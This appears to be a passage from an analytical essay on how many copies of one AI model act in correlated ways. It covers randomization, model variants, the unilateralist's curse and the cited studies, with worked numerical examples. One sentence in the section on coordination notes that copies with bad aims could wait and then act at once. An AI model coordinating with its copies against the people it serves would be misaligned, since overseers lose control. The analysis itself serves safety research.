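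Shared identifiers would matter far more in a large population. If the copies' choices have a correlation of r, the chance variation in the loss formula is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The losses in the groups with shared identifiers imply that r is about 0.88 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.84 for Gemini. In a group of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.88, the loss would be almost 900 times that of independent choices, because only independent errors shrink as the group grows. In the running example, fair coins with that correlation would have a net result of about 150.

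Telling the copies to randomize helped only a little. Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence requiring each agent to participate with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Sharing an identifier instead of having private ones still raised the loss by 0.12 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, compared with 0.17 without the sentence. More than 60 per cent of groups with a shared identifier were unanimous. With no identifier, the instruction worsened the results for GPT-6 Sol, whose copies participated 3 per cent of the time, while Gemini's copies never participated.

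Labeling the shared identifier as belonging to a record rather than to the agent also reduced the extra loss. The reduction was roughly half for GPT-6 Sol and nearly all for Gemini, though largely because Gemini's copies mostly stopped participating. When each copy saw both its own identifier and a shared record number, it relied mainly on its own, and the group did about as well as with private identifiers alone.

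In all 768 answers where the line held a private random number, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna participated if and only if the number was below one third. In a separate auditing task, models also followed external random numbers much more reliably than they randomized on their own.

These are current models, and the researchers set their predictions before collecting the data. But 21 of the 89 predictions failed, as did a separate forecast of what copies would do when their identifiers were 1 to 4. GPT-6 Luna followed the identifiers much less closely, and only 33 per cent of its groups were unanimous when their copies shared one. The tests used single decisions with invented inputs, so it is still unknown how often deployed agents pick up a shared identifier in this way.

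### Crowded bars and overloaded resources

In the El Farol bar problem, a classic puzzle in economics, people must decide whether to go to a bar without knowing what the others will do, and the night is pleasant only if not too many come. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a version in which three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to draw on a limited resource. With four agents and room for two, the resource would be overloaded in 31 per cent of rounds if each agent decided by an independent fair coin flip. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 54 per cent, and groups of larger models in 72.5 per cent. The comparison between sizes is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities the prompts gave the agents. Models like GPT-4 Turbo are also long out of date.

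In some runs, agents overloaded the resource mainly because they asked for it too often, although Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike. When three agents with "optimistic" personalities shared a resource with room for one, each asked for it nearly every time. They overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds, even though their choices were almost uncorrelated. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds, close to the 26 per cent expected if each agent independently asked with a probability of one in three.

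Adding noise does not correct such a rate. In some runs, the researchers flipped each agent's final choice 15 per cent of the time, which kept the choices more varied than temperature did. But flipping only pulls every rate towards one half. An agent that would ask 90 per cent of the time still asks 78 per cent, well above the right rate of one third.

The scoring can also lead agents to ask for the resource too often, even if they randomize perfectly to maximize the score. Mori and Johnson gave agents a point for using the resource when there was room and for staying away when it was overloaded. They calculated that, with three agents and one place, the total score is highest when each agent asks half the time, which overloads the resource in 50 per cent of rounds.

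Agents that can adjust their choices over time may get close to the right level without a set probability. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The copies could talk to others nearby, and those inside learned whether the bar was crowded (12 or more occupants). In ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12. A small excess is tolerable in a bar, but when too many customers withdraw their savings and a bank fails, they can't reverse the withdrawals and try again.

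### When everyone has the better model

The right amount of randomness also depends on how many other agents run the same model. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this in the minority game, where an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides. Agents on the less crowded side win a point, and the others lose one.

Suppose ordinary agents lean slightly towards side A, each choosing it with probability 1/2 + e, where e measures how exploitable the crowd is. Agents with a stronger model detect the lean and choose side B with probability s, the model's reliability. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. An ordinary agent then contributes 2e on average, and an agent with the stronger model contributes −(2s − 1). If a share x of the agents run the stronger model, the average choice across all agents is

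2e(1 − x) − (2s − 1)x.

As long as this is positive, A is the crowded side, and the stronger model does well by choosing B. The advantage vanishes when the average reaches zero, which happens at

x = 2e/(2e + 2s − 1).

With an exploitability of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.8, that share is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. When agents with the stronger model make up less than a quarter of a large population, they gain an average of 0.6 points per round. Above a quarter, they lose an average of 0.6 because their own choices overcrowd side B. With greater reliability, the reversal happens at a smaller share and the loss is larger.

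Private coins can prevent the loss. If each copy of the stronger model replaces its choice with a fair coin flip in a fraction m of rounds, its average contribution shrinks to −(1 − m)(2s − 1). Side B then stays the less crowded one if m is greater than

1 − 2e(1 − x)/[(2s − 1)x].

When half the agents run the stronger model, the required rate is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or two thirds. The table shows how this rate rises with the share of agents running that model, for the same exploitability and reliability.

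| Share with the stronger model | Points per round without coins | Choices to replace with coin flips | Most points per round with coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6 | none | +0.6 |
| 30% | −0.6 | 22% | +0.47 |
| 50% | −0.6 | 67% | +0.2 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 92% | +0.05 |

No fixed rate of random choice suits every row. If the copies flip coins for two thirds of their choices, they gain only 0.2 points instead of 0.6 when their share is 10 per cent, and they still lose 0.2 when it is 80 per cent. As their share approaches 100 per cent, the copies can avoid a loss only by ignoring the model's judgement almost entirely.

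Chong and colleagues ran a small pilot with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When only one agent used the stronger model, it scored 0.11 points more per round than the others. With two or three such agents the advantage was gone, and with six they scored 0.33 points less per round than the others. The advantage disappeared when the stronger model's share of the group reached about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from the agents' measured behaviour.

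The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each setting had only one to three runs, the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, and the lone agent's advantage was smaller than its margin of error. The reversal with six agents also does not show that the stronger model was predicting the other agents' choices, since six agents following any shared rule will tend to form the majority of 11.

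Giving every agent a private random number did not restore the advantage. It lowered the correlation between agents using the stronger model when there were two or six of them, but not when there were three, and the lone agent's advantage disappeared. The prompt allowed agents to use the number in any way or ignore it, and most seem to have ignored it. The simplest rule would be to choose one side for numbers below one half and the other side for the rest. The stronger model's choices matched this rule only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

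In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models used the random number every time. The prompt gave a target of one third and a goal that all the copies shared, so it was fairly obvious how to use the number. In the minority game, each agent played for itself and nothing in the prompt suggested a probability. A private number is probably of little use to a copy that has no target for how often to act.

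### What random choice requires and costs

The safest source of private random draws is ordinary code outside the model. Gu and colleagues recommend this kind of source, as do Ezaki and colleagues, who also advise drawing a fresh number for every decision. The code could also make the final choice, so that the choice always follows the draw.

The draw also has to be final. If users whose copies hold back run them again, half of those copies will act on the second attempt. In the running example, one retry raises the chance of acting from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the net result from about 1,250 to about 940. With up to four attempts, the net result falls to about 290.

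Setting the probability also requires knowing how many copies face the same decision. In the running example, the right probability is about 500 divided by the number of copies, or 1 if there are fewer than 500. A moderate error in the count does little harm when damage grows gradually. If 1,200 copies flip fair coins because the developer expected 1,000, about 600 act and the net result is still about 1,200. But with the same error, the bank with cash for 600 withdrawals would fail almost half the time. A developer can count its own copies but usually not its competitors' copies, which may be using the same bank or booking site.

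Quantilizers need this information too. They already choose at random, so private draws are enough to make copies independent when they face the same situation, but the fraction q does not adjust for the number of copies. In the earlier case, 1,000 copies with q = 0.1 take the action about 500 times. With 2,000 copies, q would have to rise to 0.2 to keep the total at about 500. If scores follow a bell curve, this change would lower the average choice from about 1.75 to about 1.4 standard deviations above an ordinary decision.

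Random choice is most wasteful when few other copies are active. A copy that is alone and flips a fair coin passes up a harmless benefit half the time, so its expected net result is about 2.5 instead of 5. If only 100 copies are running, having all of them act gives the best net result, 450, while having each flip a fair coin gives about 237 on average.

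## Giving copies different policies

Private coins make copies act differently even though they all follow the same rule. A developer can instead give copies different rules, so that two copies consistently act differently in the same situation. This is called diversification, and each deliberately different version of the policy is called a variant. In the simplest case in the running example, 500 of the 1,000 copies always act and the other 500 never act. The net result is 1,250 every time, slightly better than with private coins, but half the users never get the benefit.

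Diversification can also help with shared mistakes that coin flips can't address. If all 1,000 copies misread a tax rule, none of them chose to misread it, so there is no choice to randomize. Copies of a different variant might read the rule correctly, though how much this helps depends on how often the variants differ. Adding variants also increases the chance that one of them is bad.

### A floor under the spread

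Suppose a developer divides the 1,000 copies evenly among ten variants. All 100 copies of a variant make the same choice, and each variant acts half the time, independently of the others. The number of copies acting still averages 500, but its variance is 10 × 100² × 1/4, or 25,000. In the running example, the expected net result is 1,250 minus the variance divided by 200, which gives 1,125. If all the copies followed a single coin flip, the expected net result would be 0.

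Variants with similar training will not choose independently. Write m for the number of variants, c for the correlation between the choices of any two of them, n for the number of copies and p for the chance that a variant acts. The variance of the number acting is

n²p(1 − p)[1/m + (1 − 1/m)c].

The factor in front is the variance when all the copies follow one coin. The bracket is the average correlation between two copies picked at random. They belong to the same variant with probability 1/m, in which case they always agree, and otherwise their correlation is c. Adding variants shrinks 1/m towards zero but doesn't change c, so the variance cannot fall below c times the variance under a single shared coin. For the running example, the expected net result simplifies to 1,250(1 − 1/m)(1 − c).

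| Number of variants | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 562.5 | 312.5 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 1,125 | 1,012.5 | 562.5 | 112.5 |
| 100 | 1,237.5 | 1,113.8 | 618.8 | 123.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,248.8 | 1,123.9 | 624.4 | 124.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten variants net 562.5, and giving every copy its own variant adds only about 62. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 with ten variants adds 450. A few variants that differ more are therefore better than many similar ones. The seven trading models that Ross and colleagues tested had a floor of about one half, which corresponds to the third column of results.

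Diversification helps less when the outcome depends on a threshold. With ten independent variants of 100 copies each, the bank that can pay 600 withdrawals fails if seven or more variants withdraw, which happens about one time in six. With 100 independent variants of ten copies each, it fails just under 2 per cent of the time. If each copy flips a private coin, the bank almost never fails.

### Programs written separately

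Engineers encountered this floor long before language models. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working alone, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case much more often than independent failures would allow, and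 in some cases eight failed together. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

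A majority vote among three of the programs still lowered the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Much of the benefit of voting therefore came from overruling that program.

To find out which kind of variation matters most, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They calculated how much reliability a majority vote would gain if the programs failed independently, and what share of that gain it achieved. These are the results for votes among three programs:

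| What the programs share or vary | Share of the gain when it is the same | Share of the gain when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Varying the model helped most, but the vote still achieved less than half the possible gain. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the researchers' similarity scores convert to an average correlation of roughly 0.7 between two programs' failures. Using a different model lowered this correlation by only about 0.1, and using a different prompt lowered it by about 0.01.

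The overlap was even greater on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This makes variety less useful for limiting aggregate harm, because a policy is most likely to go wrong in unusual conditions. Variety in the programs' failures could also be superficial. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same flawed approach.

### Different base models

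The most expensive way to produce a variant is to train a new base model, the large general model from which developers make more specialized ones. Licensing another company's model is much cheaper, so it matters a great deal how independent such models are.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations between about 0.38 and 0.65 in which problems they got right. If the same correlations held for choices in the running example, five equally large variants would net between 350 and 620. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined judgements of whether claims are true, taken both from the models' answers and from probes, which read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for one type of probe, and mixing model families barely reduced the shared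 error.

Commercial services had the same problem before chatbots became common. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed three competing services on each of 11 datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the services of Microsoft, IBM and Google all failed on 12.9 per cent of recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Improvements to one company's service did little to reduce such shared failures. Inputs on which both competitors also failed made up 27 per cent of the errors a service could have fixed, but only 10 per cent of those it did fix.

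People can be less varied than machines. In the same study, dermatologists and AI models classified images of skin conditions, and the dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same images even more than the models did.

Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from overlapping data, are trained towards similar habits by people's feedback, and share the transformer architecture. No experiment has separated the effects of these three causes, but Kim and colleagues offer some guidance on which models to mix. On the larger of their leaderboards, sharing an architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a developer did. Models of similar size also agreed more.

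All these figures come from questions with right answers, some of them hard for any model, so they may not carry over to choices such as when to withdraw savings. The closest evidence on choices with no right answer is still the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, in which pairs of different models were much better at making different choices than pairs of copies.

### Variants of one base model

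Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, takes far fewer resources to make variants, but the variants seem to be much less independent. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) examined models that mark out structures in medical images. The researchers first left each pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small final layer. The errors of two systems had a correlation of 0.87 when they used the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for that layer, and 0.31 when they used different pretrained models.

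The researchers then retrained each whole model on the task. The correlation between systems with the same starting model stayed at about 0.87, while the correlation between systems with different starting models rose to 0.58 or 0.66, depending on the learning rate. Further training on shared data therefore made unrelated models more alike and did not diversify related ones. At a correlation of 0.87, even an unlimited number of variants would amount to only 1.15 independent deciders. These correlations are for errors on images, and language models fine-tuned for different purposes might differ more from one another.

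Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, were researchers at two insurance companies, which have an interest in claims that arrive together. They fine-tuned eight pretrained image models on each of four datasets. A model that did poorly on one dataset tended to do poorly on the others. Language models behaved similarly on three sets of texts about finance and emotions, but less so on a fourth that involved sorting news stories. This shows that a weak base model can harm many products at once, but because each dataset had its own inputs, it doesn't show whether two variants fail on the same input.

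### What one dataset allows

Variants trained on the same data may not make all the same errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how likely it is that k models trained on one dataset are all wrong about the same person, such as a creditworthy applicant who tries k banks. The probability depends on whether the error comes from the data or from chance in training.

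Adding models does not help if the failure comes from the data. Suppose a group makes up 1 in 1,000 applicants and the dataset contains 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group, in which case all k models may reject its creditworthy members. Reducing the chance of missing the group to below 10 per cent takes about 2,300 people, and to below 1 per cent about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, each tenfold reduction in the chance of a shared failure requires a similar amount of extra data.

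If the error comes from chance in training, running the process again with a new random seed can help. This works when the seed largely determines the model's answer about a person, so that training on another sample with the same seed would nearly always give the same answer. Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about the person, and ρ the chance that two samples give different answers with the same seed. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

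(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the chance that five models are all wrong is at most about 1 in 400, for at least 90 per cent of datasets. But training methods with such a small ρ need a great deal of data. For a few models, Cohen and colleagues recommend collecting more data and training each model on its own share. Five models trained on separate samples would all be wrong with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and would need only five times the data of one.

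A shared base model adds another common source of error. If 1 base model in 10 has a blind spot that makes every variant built on it wrong about a certain person, and variants of the other nine are always right, then three variants of one base will all be wrong 1 time in 10. If each variant instead has its own separately trained base, and the blind spots are independent, all three will be wrong 1 time in 1,000.

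The theory covers yes-or-no classification with a fixed right answer, which is much simpler than the work of a language-model agent. It still explains why a developer should find the source of a shared error before adding more variants.

### Instructions, information, thresholds and roles

Different instructions take almost no effort to write, but prompts have only a small effect on shared programming errors, which suggests that varying the instructions does little to make copies independent. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, personas made the copies only somewhat less alike.

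Withholding information from some copies also takes little effort, though it may make them less accurate. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices in California, each without one of the eight available inputs. Every pair of models had moderately to strongly correlated errors. The errors were most alike among models that lacked a minor input, such as the age of the housing, because these models still had the location and the residents' income, which provided most of the predictive power. Withholding an input therefore adds much variety only when the input is important, and the model then predicts worse without it.

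Hiding information about other copies, however, can improve results. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play six games for 20 rounds each and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. When the group gained from agreement or shared discoveries, more visibility tended to raise the total payoff or make no difference. When agents could overcrowd a bar or benefit from others' contributions without contributing their share, more visibility tended to lower the total payoff. In one game of voluntary contributions, the group did best when agents could not see one another's individual choices.

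How the agents were connected also affected results in these last games, and agents in two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge did worst. The pattern needs testing on current models, because all the agents ran on one small, old model and payoffs rose and fell irregularly as visibility increased. Hiding choices is also different from making variants, because it removes a source of similarity between copies.

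A threshold for acting is a single number, so it is easy to vary. Suppose an alarm signal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a copy acts when the signal exceeds its threshold. If every copy has a threshold of 0.5, either all act or none do, and the net result is 0. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a signal of 0.3 makes 300 copies act and a signal of 0.8 makes 800 act. The expected net result rises to about 833, the same as with three independent deciders. Trading agents that sell at different prices use the same principle.

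Spreading out the thresholds helps the bank less, because the copies all still respond to the same signal. The bank fails whenever the signal exceeds 0.6, which happens 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when all the thresholds are the same. Some copies also act on false alarms, and others act too late.

Assigning roles to copies can work better than having them choose independently, because one copy can be assigned to act and another to hold back. Yuan and colleagues' pairs of copies almost always divided up their targets when told to plan around their labels. In a large population, someone has to keep track of which copies are running and assign the roles. Rotating the roles would share the benefit among users, as coin flips do.

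### When the variants talk to one another

Differences between variants can also fade if the variants work together. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied panels of agents that wrote code, assessed job applicants or reviewed scientific papers. In the basic set-up, every agent on a panel ran on the same model but had its own role, such as security, efficiency, correctness or readability for the code reviewers. The agents gave scores, received feedback from the whole panel, and scored again, for five rounds. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds.

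In most set-ups, the variance between the agents' scores fell to about half its initial level or less. The average score also settled, and by the last round it was moving by less than about a fifth as much as at the start. Agreement did not always mean better judgement:

- **Code:** The panels cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half across 280 coding tasks. Yet some flaws, such as one that lets an attacker redirect users to another website, became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use.
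- **Hiring:** The researchers told one evaluator to favour stereotyped outcomes for two rounds. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the instruction was gone.
- **Peer review:** Across 1,950 conference papers, the gap between the best- and worst-scored research areas widened from round to round.

Neither more randomness nor a mixture of models solved these problems. Different seeds changed the scores and the details of the code, but the same flaws and biases returned. To test mixtures, the researchers tried all six ways of pairing three models as code writer and reviewers, gave each hiring evaluator a different model, and rotated three models through the roles in peer review. Particular security flaws still became more common, bias spread, and the gap between research areas widened.

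This is good evidence that mixing models is not enough when agents discuss their work. Mixing may still reduce the problems, since the study tested whether they persisted, not how much smaller they became. Discussion is also meant to produce some convergence, and the study had no human panels for comparison. For copies that serve separate users and never exchange messages, the more worrying result is that models from different families introduced the same security flaws, so one attack could work on many programs with unrelated owners.

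### What variety costs

When one model is clearly the best, users whose copy runs a different model get worse results. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, 80 per cent of the programs by the strongest model, GPT-OSS, were fully correct, compared with less than 30 per cent for the weakest models. Even with voting, the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

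The running example shows how much quality can fall before variety stops being worthwhile. Suppose ten independent variants replace a single policy whose copies all follow one coin, and an action is worth 5 to the user if the best variant takes it and 4.5 if any other does. The expected net result is 900, compared with 1,125 if all the variants were equally good. The gain from variety disappears if the average value of an action falls by 45 per cent, or by 22.5 per cent if the variants have a correlation of 0.5.

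Private coins would give about 1,250 while keeping the best model in every copy, so they are the better remedy if the only problem is that copies act at the same time. Weaker variants are easier to justify when the danger is that copies make the same mistake.

Users also lose consistency. Two people with the same question may get different advice, and an agent that moves to another variant may no longer behave as its user expects. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends varying models, training, prompts and methods of reasoning, but accepts that this may mean "trade-offs in single-agent consistency or efficiency". The developer has to test each variant separately, and a problem that affects only one variant in ten is easier to miss in a general test.

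### When several policies are equally good

Variety doesn't make users worse off when they have no reason to prefer one action to another. Suppose 1,000 copies can use any of 100 equally good booking sites. If 100 variants each have a different favourite site and serve ten users, the total harm is 100 × 10²/200, or 50. If all the copies have the same favourite, it is 1,000²/200, or 5,000. The variants need to differ only in their favourite site.

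Many whole models may also fit the same data about equally well while disagreeing about individual cases, which researchers call model multiplicity. But equal accuracy does not guarantee useful variety. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time might fail on exactly the same tenth of cases or have no failures in common. Cohen and colleagues point out that the models need not differ much overall, as long as they make errors on different cases.

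A developer that already has several equally good models can deploy them all without lowering average quality, but creating them for this purpose is harder. Ganesh and colleagues tested only new random seeds and mixtures of existing models because, they note, training several distinct models is computationally infeasible for the most advanced language models. Variety without loss of quality is therefore most realistic in small matters, such as which site to use or when to run an errand, and for smaller models that a developer can afford to train many times.

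## When one shared policy is safer than many

A developer with several good variants must still decide whether a mixture is safer than the best one alone. Some researchers favour variety on principle. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes work concluding that perfect AI alignment is mathematically impossible and recommending an ecosystem of different systems that balance and correct one another. *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues for communities of models instead of a single, maximally powerful one.

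For a population of copies, the safety argument for variety has four premises:

- Copies of one policy share its flaws.
- Harm grows faster than the number of copies that fail.
- Different variants fail independently.
- Each variant is as safe as the single policy it replaces.

### Twenty variants against one policy

Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw that makes every copy fail. If a developer runs 1,000 copies, either all of them fail or none do. If the developer instead divides the copies evenly among 20 variants, each with its own independent 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one variant is flawed is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The expected number of failing copies is 10 in both cases.

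If harm grows with the square of the number of copies that fail, expected harm is proportional to the average of that square. For the single policy, this average is 1 per cent of 1,000², or 10,000. With several variants, the number of flawed variants has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.198, so its average square is 0.2² + 0.198, or 0.238. Each variant has 50 copies, so the average square of the number of failing copies is 0.238 × 50², or 595. Variety therefore cuts the expected harm by a factor of about 17.

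| How harm depends on the copies that fail | One policy | Twenty variants |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster if any copy fails | 1% chance | 18% chance |
| Harm proportional to the number failing | 10 | 10 |
| Harm proportional to the square of the number | 10,000 | 595 |
| Wrong tax returns left after the office corrects 50 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Bank fails if more than 600 copies withdraw by mistake | 1% chance | almost no chance |

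The tax office runs out of capacity slightly more often with 20 variants than with one shared policy, 1.7 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. But when it does run out, it usually has only 50 returns too many instead of 950.

The 18 per cent in the first row holds only if nobody reacts to warning signs. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the same formula as an estimate of the chance that at least one AI subsystem causes a catastrophe, partly because developers may see failed attempts and respond. If a flaw causes small incidents first, a developer with 20 variants can withdraw the 50 copies of the flawed variant and keep the other 950 running, but this doesn't help if the first failure is the disaster.

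### Do all the copies really fail?

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, while faults in separate models stay local and average out as the number of agents grows. Its figures illustrate this difference but do not estimate the risk in any real market.

A shared flaw doesn't always make every copy fail at once. If the flaw affects only one task in ten and the users' tasks are unrelated, about 100 of the 1,000 copies fail. Harm that grows with the square of the number of failures is then about a hundredth of what it would be if all the copies failed. They do all fail at once if they meet the trigger at the same time, such as a particular date or a widely read news story. Copies also share strengths. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, they kept the price closer to the true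 value as long as their information was accurate.

Researchers disagree about how far further training can separate systems with a common origin. In the online debate *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, one participant argued that whether a system does what people want depends heavily on its fine-tuning, which is likely to differ between tasks. This participant still expected systems to end up alike in that respect, but only because people would work to make them so. Another replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mainly determines which task it does. Image systems built on one pretrained model made errors with a correlation of 0.87, which gives the reply some support, although this result concerns perception rather than aims.

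### When variants are correlated or less safe

Independence is the weakest premise, since variants from different companies share many errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. If the flaws of any two of the 20 variants have a correlation of c, the average square becomes

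9,900 × (0.05 + 0.95c) + 100.

At a correlation of 0.5 this is about 5,300, so variety only halves the expected harm. But correlation also reduces the danger of variety, because correlated variants are closer to a single policy. Suppose that half the time a common cause makes the variants either all flawed or all sound, and otherwise each is flawed or sound independently. The chance that at least one is flawed then falls from 18 to just under 10 per cent.

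The variants may also be less safe than the policy they replace. If harm grows with the square of the number of flawed copies, each of the 20 variants could have a nearly 8 per cent chance of being flawed before the expected harm matched that of one policy with a 1 per cent chance. But at 8 per cent, the chance that at least one variant is flawed is 81 per cent.

Variants that score equally on a standard test may not be equally safe. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on models that perform about equally well. Such models can differ in how fairly they treat groups and how well they handle unfamiliar inputs, but only about a quarter of the papers examined differences beyond predictions and explanations. A developer therefore has to test each variant for the flaws that matter.

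Splitting a fixed number of test runs among variants can cancel the benefit of variety. Suppose a new policy has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that shows up in 1 of every 1,000 test runs, and the developer repairs any flaw it finds. After 3,000 runs, a single policy has a 1 per cent chance of still being flawed. With 20 variants, each gets only 150 runs and has a 17 per cent chance of still being flawed. If 1,000 copies are divided equally among the variants, the average square of the number of flawed copies is about 37,000, nearly four times as high as if all the copies ran the single policy. The developer would need about six times as many test runs in total to bring that average down to the single policy's level.

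### What variants lose by thinking differently

Similarity helps when agents have to settle on the same meeting place or file format without talking. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model were better at matching each other's choices on purpose than different models were.

In the homogeneity debate, one participant argued that structurally similar AI systems would find it easy to cooperate. A critic replied that people are structurally similar too and often fail to reach agreements, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each serves a different user. Easy coordination is dangerous when the shared policy has bad aims, because the copies could all wait for the best moment and then act at once.

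### The least cautious decider

Variety can do harm even when no variant has a flaw, because honest judgements differ. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to start a plague by releasing them in 1859. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of a general problem. When any one of many people can take an action that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the person with the most optimistic estimate of its value.

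In their model, N deciders all want the common good. Each estimates the action's value with an independent error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one decider wrongly sees a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One decider acts 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50 per cent with four deciders and 97 per cent with 20. But if the true value is +1, having many deciders helps, because somebody will almost certainly take the beneficial action.

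A thousand copies of one policy act as a single decision-maker only if they all make the same estimate. If each copy judges from its own noisy information, at least one will almost certainly act. A developer who wants to avoid the unilateralist's curse therefore has to make the copies share the decision as well as the policy.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Deciders can pool their information, or each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower, and so act only on estimates above a threshold that rises with the number of deciders. If the true values of possible actions are spread around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 for two deciders and 1 for four. The group can also let one member decide for all, or hold a vote. Differing judgements are dangerous only when each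 member can act alone, and a vote puts them to use. With five deciders and an action whose true value is −1, somebody acts 58 per cent of the time if each is free to act, 16 per cent if one decides for all, and 3 per cent if a majority has to agree.

The opposite problem arises when everyone has to agree, because the most pessimistic member can block a good action. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has this power through its veto.

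Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour conformity, since mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. A commenter there proposed a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." For AI variants, this could mean each one judges separately but irreversible actions need majority approval.

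Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* makes a similar point about people in power. A more diverse group is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy things of value, but this matters only if one person can do great damage alone, which Forethought considers somewhat unlikely.

### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

The benefit of variety discussed so far is that it limits the damage from flaws. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when it works normally and is more accurate than any alternative.

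In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

As a simplified example, suppose two firms are hiring from a pool with one outstanding candidate and the rest ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put this candidate first puts them last, too low for either firm to reach.

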